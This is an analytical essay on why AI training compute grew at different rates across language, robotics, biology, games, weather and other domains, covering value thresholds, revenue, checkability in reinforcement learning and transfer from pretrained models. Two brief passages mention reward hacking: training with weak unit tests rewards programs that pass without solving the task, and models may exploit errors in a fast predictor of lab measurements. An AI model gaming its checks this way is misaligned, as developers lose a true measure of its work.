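The model assumes that every reduction in error is worth the same, which is wrong for many products. A robot that drops every third plate is useless in a kitchen, and it would still be useless after a small improvement. Sartor and Thompson note that factories and homes often need success rates above 99 per cent. In the experiments they collected, the best success rate per experiment averaged 67 per cent.

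Suppose that a product is worth nothing until the reducible error falls to T, and worth W from then on. The compute it needs is

C_T = (B/T)^(1/α),

and the developer should buy exactly that much if it costs less than W, and otherwise none. The exponent now matters enormously, because its inverse is the power to which the required improvement is raised. Going from 67 to 99 per cent success cuts the error 33-fold. If the error has no floor, that takes about 115,000 times the compute with an exponent of 0.3, and about 60 billion times with the 0.141 that Sartor and Thompson found for robotics. If the floor is above 1 per cent, no amount of compute is enough.

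Thresholds can also appear in the measurements. Sartor and Thompson found that in 10 of 125 experiments on model size and 18 of 275 on data, robots never succeeded at the smallest scale but did at a larger one. A developer who had tested only the smallest scale would have seen no return. Such cases may be more common than these counts suggest, because researchers tend to report the tasks on which their robots succeed.

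With a threshold, compute can stop growing even while chips keep getting cheaper. Once the product is good enough, a developer can train it for less money each year and has no reason to train a larger one. In the smooth model, compute stops growing only if V/p does. In a domain with one main use, compute might start low, rise quickly, and then stop growing. A general language model has thousands of uses, from correcting spelling to writing software, and each may need a different level of quality. If these thresholds are spread out, every improvement makes some new use worthwhile, and total value rises almost as smoothly as the simple model assumes.

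## Do commercial returns explain the differences?

Developers may use more compute in domains where they expect more revenue. They can sell a general language model to programmers, lawyers and students, but a program that plays StarCraft II has almost no buyers. If expected revenue explains the differences in compute, the domains with the largest markets should have the largest training runs, and compute should rise when a domain's commercial prospects improve.

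### What language models cost and earn

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models that were among the ten largest when they came out. The estimates included electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run. By this measure, costs grew 2.4x per year between 2016 and 2023 (95 per cent interval 2.0x to 3.1x). GPT-4 was the most expensive, at about $40 million. Buying the hardware used to train it would have cost about $800 million, but that hardware remained usable afterwards.

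Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5x per year, and that a dollar has bought 49 per cent more chip performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to the 5x growth in compute for the largest language models. Cost growth may have sped up by less than the difference between this estimate and the earlier one by Cottier and colleagues. Their rate rose to 2.9x, with an interval of 2.3x to 3.8x, when they left out models trained on Google's own chips, which have no public price.

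Revenue has grown at least as fast. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). That is roughly the rate at which the value of reducing error has to grow in the simple spending model, which is 4.4x per year.

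Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that, by Anthropic's own figures, the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its revenue in that quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

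These amounts fit the commercial explanation, but they don't establish whether revenue drove the growth in compute or resulted from it. Better models attract more customers, so revenue would rise with compute even if developers had increased compute for some other reason.

### Most spending never appears in a model's total

In addition to training the models it releases, a company pays for compute to serve customers, run experiments and train models it never releases. Epoch AI compared three companies' spending on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

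| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are uncertain because Epoch AI had to assume rental prices and how efficiently the chips ran, but they are still much lower than researchers had expected. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's share implies that development costs about ten times as much as the final run, although that figure includes research not tied to any one model.

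Spending can therefore grow quickly without a matching rise in recorded training compute. Epoch AI's method gives a rough price for a run of 1e26 FLOP, a level that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. If it runs at 25 per cent of that peak and rents for $2 an hour, one dollar buys about 4.5e17 FLOP, and a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $225 million. That is around 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Across Epoch AI's ranges for pretraining efficiency and rental prices ($1.50 to $3 an hour), the cost could be from about half to two and a half times $225 million. Reinforcement learning would cost more per FLOP.

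Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, are an even clearer example. They are central to Meta's business. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and cites outside estimates that about half of Meta's compute went to recommenders in mid-2025. Revenue seems to have attracted a great deal of compute to a domain outside language. But recommenders must constantly rank content for billions of users, so much of that compute probably goes into running them rather than training them.

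### Large runs outside language are cheap

The same formula gives the approximate cost of repeating some of the largest training runs in other domains on rented H800s.

| Domain | Model | Developer | FLOP | Cost to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8e25 | $85 million |
| Biology | ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale | 1.1e24 | $2.5 million |
| Robotics | GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | 5.8e23 | $1.3 million |
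| Vision | ViT-22B | Google | 1.9e23 | $430,000 |
| Games | AlphaStar | DeepMind | 1.1e23 | $250,000 |
| Earth science | Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 4.0e22 | $90,000 |
| Speech | ContextNet + Noisy Student | Google | 8.2e21 | $18,000 |

These costs leave out staff, data and experiments, and the developers paid more at the time because they used older chips. Even so, most of the companies in the table could have afforded runs many times larger. Low revenue might explain why they didn't want to pay for them.

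Universities and small firms do much of the work in biology. According to Epoch AI, Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM on 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. That is about 3 million chip-hours, or $4.5 million at an illustrative price of $1.50 per chip-hour, which few university groups could pay. Meta and Google DeepMind regularly train models for other purposes with ten to a hundred times as much compute as the leading protein models.

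Developers of biology models also rarely charge for access. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of the models in its dataset were free to download. A company can profit from drugs it designs with a model, but only after years of laboratory work and clinical trials. A larger training run does little to shorten that work. Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, raised $600 million in March 2025 to discover drugs, far more than the roughly $90,000 it would cost to repeat AlphaFold 3's training run.

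Smaller firms can afford less additional compute than such comparisons suggest. EvolutionaryScale announced $142 million of funding when it released ESM3 in June 2024. ESM3's final training run would cost less than 2 per cent of that. But if final runs made up 10 to 23 per cent of the company's research compute, as at the three language model companies, that compute would cost $11 million to $26 million in total, or up to 18 per cent of the funding. A run ten times larger, with a proportional increase in experiments, could have used all of the funding.

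Speech models have paying customers. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, said that its annual recurring revenue passed $330 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about 90 times as much. If compute were proportional to revenue, the largest language models would use about 90 times as much compute as the largest speech models, but Grok 4 used 61,000 times as much as the largest speech-only model on Epoch AI's list. ElevenLabs has not published its training compute, so its models may have used much more than any speech-only model on the list.

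In weather forecasting, revenue is harder to identify because public agencies give many forecasts away. Huawei trained the four networks of Pangu-Weather on 192 chips for about 16 days each. A company of Huawei's size could have paid for a far larger run. Weak commercial returns are one plausible reason it didn't, and another is that a larger model would not have produced better forecasts. The size of the run alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

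### A robot cannot wait for a large model

A domain can also have large expected revenue and still need small models. A one-second delay doesn't make a chatbot's answer worse, but it can make a robot miss a cup that has moved. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) explain in *Where Does a Robot Think* that language model developers train a model first and then work out how to serve it, while robot developers start with the hardware and design a model to fit. Most leading robot models have between 5 billion and 14 billion parameters.

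NVIDIA's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters, illustrates the problem. It predicts video of what will happen next and works out the robot's movements from it. It needed two GB200 data-centre chips to do this about seven times a second. Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's leading computer for robots, has about a tenth of the speed of one comparable data-centre chip, so DreamZero would manage less than one update a second on it. Putting the larger chip on the robot would not work either, because it draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A humanoid robot's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, so the chip alone would drain it in about an hour and a half.

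Phones impose similar limits on speech recognition and translation that have to work without a connection. In each case the limit applies to the number of parameters, N, and only indirectly to training compute. From C ≈ 6ND, a model with 14 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1-405B, would take

6 × 1.4 × 10^10 × 1.6 × 10^13 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training compute of 1.3e24 FLOP is nearly 400 times less than Grok 4's, so the limit on model size could account for much of the gap between robotics and the frontier. It doesn't account for all of it, because the largest amount of robot-specific training on record is about 1e23 FLOP, 13 times less than 1.3e24. To reach 1.3e24, developers would also need about as many useful tokens as a large text dataset contains. They could use still more compute by training a large model, then training a small one to imitate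 it.

The limit on size is also becoming less strict. Many robot models have a planning layer, which updates the plan a few times a second, and an action layer, which turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The planning layer is larger and can tolerate a short delay, so it can run in a data centre. Chiam and colleagues tested DreamZero on a B300, a recent data-centre chip, using a simplified procedure whose effect on the robot's performance they had not checked. With seven robots sharing the chip, 99 per cent of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds, assuming that the chip was nearby, and each response gave a robot 1.6 seconds of movement. Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on a separate H100, although Figure runs its Helix model on the robot.

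A lack of funding does not seem to have been the obstacle in robotics. Figure raised $675 million in February 2024 and released Helix a year later. Physical Intelligence raised $400 million in November 2024 and released π0.5 the following April. Repeating either model's training would cost $200,000 or less, including the base model, so each company had raised about 3,000 times the cost of its training run. Chiam and colleagues point out that most of the capital in robotics has to go into robots and factories. But 1 per cent of Figure's round would have paid for more than 30 training runs the size of Helix's.

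### Compute rose before revenue did

The main weakness of the commercial explanation is timing, because the fastest growth came when OpenAI had hardly any sales. OpenAI announced its first commercial product, paid access to its models, in June 2020. GPT-3, which used 17,000 times as much training compute as GPT-1, had appeared the month before. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

Growth in the largest training runs stayed at about 5x per year after revenue arrived, but revenue may have kept it from slowing. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, which a well-funded laboratory could treat as a research expense. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and very few companies would pay that much for a model they did not expect to sell.

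Game-playing systems also show that companies will pay for large training runs without a product to sell. Cottier and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero was the most expensive model of 2017, at about $600,000. Sevilla and colleagues cited $35 million, nearly 60 times as much. Cottier and colleagues counted only the value that Google's chips lost during training, based on an estimate of what the chips cost to make. But they expect such figures to be accurate within a factor of five, so their method probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. DeepMind had no plan to recover the cost by selling a Go program, though it may have expected the research or the publicity to pay off in other ways.

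Every non-language training run in the table would now cost less than the $4.6 million estimated for GPT-3. Large companies have already paid such sums for research alone. Low revenue therefore better explains why no one has built a billion-dollar weather model than why the largest existing one would cost only $90,000 to train again.

### Did investors expect the revenue?

A defender of the commercial account can reply that investors pay for future revenue, so compute should rise before revenue does. Anthropic's recent history supports this. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure and earned $2.5 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-data firm Sacra. In the same months of 2026, it spent $18.8 billion and earned $33.2 billion. Investors who covered the earlier shortfall must have expected revenue to grow. By November 2026,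 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Hutcheson uses Anthropic as an example in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow compute growth.

There is also some evidence that commercial returns were expected before GPT-3. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its technology to cover its costs. But GPT-2 had come out five months earlier, and much of the growth in training compute since GPT-1 had already happened by then.

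The reply becomes circular if the only evidence for high expectations is high spending, because any domain with large training runs would then count as promising. Epoch AI's study of MiniMax has a version of this problem. It estimates that the video model Hailuo 02 accounted for about 40 per cent of what the company spent on final training runs in 2025, while Hailuo brought in 32.7 per cent of revenue. This match is weak evidence for the commercial account, because the video model's cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and Epoch AI judged its estimate reasonable partly on the grounds that training spending tends to follow commercial importance.

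A better test would use a measure of expected revenue recorded before the training run, such as the company's valuation, though this is a rough measure. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, so they must have expected very large sales. If expected revenue were enough to produce large training runs, Figure's later models should use far more compute than Helix did. If their training runs remain small, there must be another cause, such as the supply of robot data or limits on model size.

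Another test is to look for events that changed expected revenue while chips, data and scaling laws stayed the same. The launch of ChatGPT was close to such an event. In August 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that Meta had disbanded its protein-folding team, which built ESM2, as it shifted towards commercial AI. Meta could easily have afforded larger protein models and apparently stopped for commercial reasons, although the small gain from its last increase in model size may also have contributed. Former members of the team founded EvolutionaryScale and trained ESM3 with 15 times the compute of ESM2-15B, so some investors did expect protein models to make money.

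Compute contracts can also show whether developers foresaw demand. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on computing capacity it had bought at short notice, which Nolan reports was significantly more expensive than capacity under long-term contracts. The short-notice purchases suggest that demand exceeded the company's forecasts, though a shortage of long-term capacity could also have led to them.

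The most direct evidence would be dated internal revenue forecasts and a breakdown of each company's compute by domain. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. If those reports separated language from biology, robotics and speech, outsiders could check whether a domain's share of compute rose after its revenue forecasts improved, or whether the forecasts improved only after larger models proved useful.

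## Does it matter how easily results can be checked?

Programming is one of the skills customers pay for in language models, but it also has a technical advantage, which is that running a program shows at once whether it works. In reinforcement learning, an inexpensive and reliable check like this lets a developer turn compute into feedback a model can learn from. If each check takes weeks, more chips help much less. Domains might therefore differ in training compute because they differ in checkability, meaning how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can score an answer as right or wrong.

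### From a passed test to a better model

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The developer has a set of unit tests, which are small trials with known answers. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 different programs, choosing its tokens partly at random.
2. A computer runs each program on the tests. A program that passes them all gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. Say that 4 pass.
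3. The training software subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The 4 successful programs now have +0.75 and the other 12 have −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful programs more likely and those in the others less likely.
5. The updated model goes on to other problems.

If all 16 programs pass, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. The tests also have to be thorough, or training will reward programs that pass them without solving the problem.

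Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this method on mathematics problems with known answers. In their standard setup, each update uses 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. Their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, had 7,400 updates. At the standard batch size, that many updates would take 5.7 million attempts. If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, and each token takes 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to learn from, the total is

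5.7 × 10^6 × 10^4 × 8 × 8 × 10^9 ≈ 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

The whole set had only about 53,000 problems. At 100 tokens per problem, the formula for text would allow less than 1e13 FLOP of efficient training. With an automatic check, training on a small set of problems can make use of hundreds of millions of times as much compute.

Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts because each check gives the model little information. A pass or fail provides at most one bit, and here the model gets only one every 10,000 tokens, whereas in pretraining it gets a right answer for every token.

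Checking the output of a model that designs proteins takes much longer. To find out whether a new antibody binds to its target, a laboratory has to order the DNA, put it into cells, wait for them to make the protein, purify it and measure the binding. Even if all this took only a week, 7,400 updates would take 142 years. Measuring thousands of proteins in parallel would allow more attempts per update, but each update would still have to wait for the results of the previous one. Developers can instead use a program that predicts the measurement, which is fast, but the model may learn to exploit errors in the predictions.

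### Wei's argument

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule, which he called verifier's law, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives five properties that make a task suitable:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
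- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the score closely follows the real quality of the solution;
- the score can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

The most important factor is how hard an answer is to check compared with how hard it is to find. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. A new diet takes a minute to propose but years to test. Developers can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of unit tests.

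Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. He said that verifiability best predicts which tasks AI can learn to do well, and added that a model must be able to restart a task and attempt it many times. When a real robot folds shirts, the results are hard to check and the task is hard to restart and repeat many times.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have much less evidence about how fast AI improves at tasks that are hard to check. The rule also covers only which tasks AI will solve, and not how much compute they will take. A task that is very easy to learn may need only a small training run.

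### What checks have added to language models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, which it had trained from its base model DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning. Simple rules checked the model's output by comparing answers with known ones and running code. According to Epoch AI, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 training steps.

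However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Checking the final answer does not prevent this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a later stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Khatri and colleagues measured how far such training can go. In experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours, they found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

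R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the amount of compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2, which means that twice C_mid brings 80 per cent of the possible gain and ten times C_mid brings 99 per cent. Beyond that, more compute brings almost no further gain unless the developer raises the ceiling.

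A better method or a larger model can raise A. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 16 experts, did better than the 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth as much reinforcement learning.

The quality of pretraining matters too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with a lower pretraining loss solved more problems after reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became more consistent as the compute for reinforcement learning grew. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes the same effect in a coding model from the software company Cursor. So in language models, having good ways to check results makes pretraining more valuable rather than replacing it.

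### How much compute this training takes

Pretraining used to account for 90 to 99 per cent of a language model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, its likely base model.

Epoch AI puts the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75 per cent, based on 100,000 hours on H800 chips. The lower figure is more plausible. Even at the H800's full speed of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, 100,000 hours would come to 3.6e23 FLOP, about a tenth of the 3.4e24 used to train DeepSeek-V3. Chips run far below full speed in reinforcement learning, so the actual share would be smaller.

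The share then rose quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If Grok 4 started from Grok 3's base model, Epoch AI's figures for the two models imply that the additional training made up 30 per cent of Grok 4's training compute.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about 10x every three to five months, a rate that could not last. If reasoning compute started at a tenth of pretraining compute, which was growing 4x to 5x per year, it would catch up in about four to seven months. After that, it could grow only about as fast as developers' total compute. Like the early growth in language models' training compute, this growth was fast partly because it started from a low level.

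It is less clear how far the share has risen since. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025) describes spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that by January 2026, leading laboratories were concentrating on increasing this spending. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) claims that training after pretraining now takes more compute than pretraining at frontier laboratories. Its clearest evidence is Cursor's statement that this was true of Composer 1.5, but that is a specialised coding model, so the statement is weak evidence about the largest general models.

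### Games have perfect checks

Games meet almost all the conditions in Wei's argument. The rules determine who won, a computer can play thousands of games at once, and every game can start over. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, so it can generate as many training games as its developer can pay for. Its opponent improves as it does, so the program avoids the problem of attempts that all succeed or all fail.

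If good checks were enough to keep training compute growing, it should have grown for longer in games than anywhere else. Epoch AI's list shows a rise and then a fall:

| Model | What it plays | Published | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Go | January 2016 | 1.9e21 |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | October 2019 | 1.1e23 |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | December 2019 | 6.7e22 |
| Student of Games | Chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard | December 2021 | 3.7e22 |
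| DreamerV3 | Many video games, including Minecraft | January 2023 | 2.2e20 |

DreamerV3 used 500 times less compute than AlphaStar, though these figures may not all treat simulated play in the same way.

Sevilla and colleagues suggested three possible reasons for finding no consistent trend in games: too few data points, different scaling laws for different games, and a lack of systematic effort by developers. The list supports all three. It has few game-playing models in any year. Pluribus, which beat professional players at six-player poker in 2019, took 6.6e16 FLOP. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, took about 1.7 million times as much later that year. A trend line through both would reflect the difference between the two games more than growth over time.

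The largest projects took unusual effort. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough cost of $12 million for AlphaStar and suggest that media attention might have justified such sums. A company that wants to show that its program can compete with the best human players has less reason to pay for a larger run once it has done so. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 program from scratch using only a fifth of the original compute.

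Some games remained unsolved, so success is only part of the explanation. Researchers designed Craftax, an exploration game, in 2024 to test reinforcement learning. The best published score was 20.6 per cent until Zheng, Lyle and colleagues reached 54.0 per cent in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They used a standard learning method and 1e19 FLOP, about 11,000 times less than AlphaStar. That much compute would cost about $110 on rented H800s running at 5 per cent of peak speed. Nobody had published a score that high before, even though the game's results could be checked perfectly and left plenty of room for improvement.

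Zheng and colleagues could also predict the returns fairly well. They ran agents on the same set of game worlds, counted which scored higher in each, and calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure relative strength. In Craftax, the fitted line rose by 224 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with ten times the compute should outscore the other in about 78 per cent of worlds. The last tenfold increase, to 1e19 FLOP, added only about 120 points, so returns may have been starting to shrink.

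The game's own score was much harder to predict than the Elo rating. A score can be checked perfectly and still not rise smoothly as the agent learns. At one stage, agents learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more than fighting enemies, so they stopped fighting. Because of this switch, a smaller model that had seen more of the game did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not hold for all games, which supports the second of Sevilla and colleagues' reasons.

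### Every weather forecast meets the weather

Weather forecasts are also easy to check. Anyone can compare a forecast of tomorrow's temperature with the actual temperature a day later, and rank forecasts by the size of their errors. Developers don't have to wait, because they can test a model on past weather that was not in its training data.

Compute in this domain rose very fast and then fell:

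| Model | Developer | Published | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetNet | Google | March 2020 | 9.5e18 |
| FourCastNet | NVIDIA and others | February 2022 | 3.5e20 |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | July 2023 | 4.0e22 |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | November 2023 | 2.1e22 |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8.2e20 |
| FGN | Google DeepMind | June 2025 | 9.6e21 |

Training compute grew about 4,200-fold from MetNet to Pangu-Weather, or 13x per year. Two years later, FGN used about a quarter as much as Pangu-Weather. Google DeepMind kept developing new weather models, but neither GenCast nor FGN used as much compute as GraphCast.

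Weather is a less direct test of the argument than games, because checking a forecast does not create new training data. A Go program can generate millions of new games by playing itself, while weather records grow only as time passes. Forty years of hourly records contain about 350,000 snapshots, many of them nearly identical to the one an hour earlier. Easy checking was not enough to keep compute growing for weather models, possibly because they were limited by a lack of data.

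### The timing is wrong for language

Training compute for language models grew fastest before 2020, long before reinforcement learning with automatic checks used a noticeable share of it, so this kind of training cannot have caused that growth. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, when OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

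It does not seem to have sped up growth afterwards either. Epoch AI still gives a single growth rate, 5x per year, for the compute used to train the largest language models since 2020. Developers may have changed how they divide their compute more than how fast they increase it.

The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, five months after the estimated change, so reinforcement learning can be the main cause only if the estimated date is somewhat too early. Capabilities can also improve faster without compute growing faster, if a new method improves models with little extra compute.

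Predictions in language model pretraining are easy to check, because each one can be compared with the real next word. This probably helps to explain why pretraining works on such a large scale. But pretraining works the same way on proteins, DNA, pictures and recordings, so easy checking cannot explain why training compute grew at different rates in these domains.

### Which skills get the compute

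Checkability may matter more within general models than between domains. SemiAnalysis points out that when OpenAI trained o1, the largest gains came in areas with checkable answers. According to Epoch AI, o1 scored 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems and 77 per cent on difficult science questions, compared with 50 and 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of that improvement came from letting the model think for longer before it answered. Epoch AI estimates that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if used for further pretraining.

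Returns like these give developers good reason to use additional compute on skills that a computer can check. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together, and both skills improved along predictable curves. A comparison of domains would not show a shift toward such skills, because the records count a language model's training on code, mathematics or chemistry questions as language.

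The effect of easy checking is hard to separate from that of commercial returns, because programming is both easy to check and valuable. Competition mathematics is a better test because it is easy to check but has few paying customers. DeepSeek and other developers have still used it heavily in reinforcement learning, which suggests that easy checking matters on its own, although developers may also hope that training on mathematics will improve reasoning that customers pay for.

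Developers can also make more skills checkable by training a model to do the checking. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), a simple check of the final answer takes little compute but gives little information, while a trained checker can score the intermediate steps but needs compute of its own. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" for their model's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If such checkers become reliable for essays or legal advice, those skills could also receive more compute. They would help much less with a new antibody, because a laboratory would still have to make it and measure how well it binds.

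## Do general pretrained models replace separate large training runs?

Compute for a domain's own training runs can also stop growing because its developers can use a model someone else has trained. A base model trained on web text has already learned grammar and many facts, so it may need only a little fine-tuning to classify financial news or translate contracts. If that works well enough, developers in the domain stop pretraining their own models. The domain then no longer has a separate compute trend, although the total compute used to train its models, including the base model's pretraining, may keep rising.

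### How much data a base model is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this effect at OpenAI. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted the formula

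D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python,

D_T ≈ 19,000 × (3 × 10^5)^0.18 × (4 × 10^7)^0.38 ≈ 1.4 × 10^8 characters.

Pretraining was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the developer had. Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of about 1,000 off their measured curves for this example, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two. Either way, a developer without a base model would need hundreds of times as much data, and each pass over it would take hundreds of times as much compute. This comparison leaves out the compute used for pretraining, which someone else has already done.

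By this formula, doubling the Python data raises D_T by only 13 per cent, while doubling the model's size raises it by 30 per cent. Models trained from scratch on a small Python dataset stopped improving as they got larger, but pretrained models kept improving. A developer with little data therefore has good reason to look for a larger base model and much less reason to pretrain one.

The advantage shrinks as the domain's own data grow. With 30 million characters of Python, the multiplier for the same model would be about 11. Pretraining could even do harm: the smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues called this effect ossification, because the pretrained parameters seemed to have become too fixed to adapt to the new data. They tested transfer only to Python and did not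 study how the gain depends on the amount of pretraining.

### Where transfer runs out

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, filled part of that gap by fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters from 15 different points in its pretraining. In slightly changed notation, the fitted law is

L = (A·P^(−a) + G)·F^(−b) + E

P is the number of pretraining steps, F is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the irreducible error and G is the transfer gap. More pretraining shrinks the term A·P^(−a) towards zero but doesn't reduce G. Once that term is negligible, only more data from the domain can reduce the error.

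The gap varied widely between the five datasets. For recent mathematics papers, the gap was 0.17, and the pretraining term had fallen to about 0.04 by the end of pretraining, at 143,000 steps. Unlimited further pretraining would remove the term but not the gap, so it would reduce the reducible error by about a fifth. For an encyclopedia of a fictional world, the gap was 2.57 and the term 0.05, so further pretraining could remove only about 2 per cent of the reducible error.

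A small gap does not always mean a base model is useful. Barnett expected a large gap for the house cat genome, which has little in common with web text, but found a gap of only 0.55. The irreducible error was very high, which suggests that the sequence contained little that the model could learn. Barnett tested a single model size and thinks larger models may have smaller gaps.

Longer pretraining also changes how a model responds to later training. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) ran more than 450 training runs on models with up to a billion parameters. When they continued training on code or mathematics, models with longer pretraining started from a lower loss but improved more slowly. The scaling exponent for this later training fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

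In *EvoLM* (2025), the benefit of general pretraining for later training in a domain levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and on some tasks more pretraining made the final model worse. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) predicts by extrapolation that models begin to lose their ability to learn new data much later, after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

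These results give domain developers two reasons to keep their own training small. A good base model has less left to learn, and it learns less from each additional token.

### Translation, finance and image recognition

In three areas, a large specialised model came out shortly before or after general models took over much of its work. The table compares the training compute of some of the largest specialised models with that of the largest model of any kind at the time, using figures from Epoch AI.

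| Area | Model | Released | FLOP | Largest of any kind, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6e21 | 1 |
| Translation | GShard (dense) | June 2020 | 4.8e22 | 6 |
| Translation | NLLB | July 2022 | 1.8e22 | 150 |
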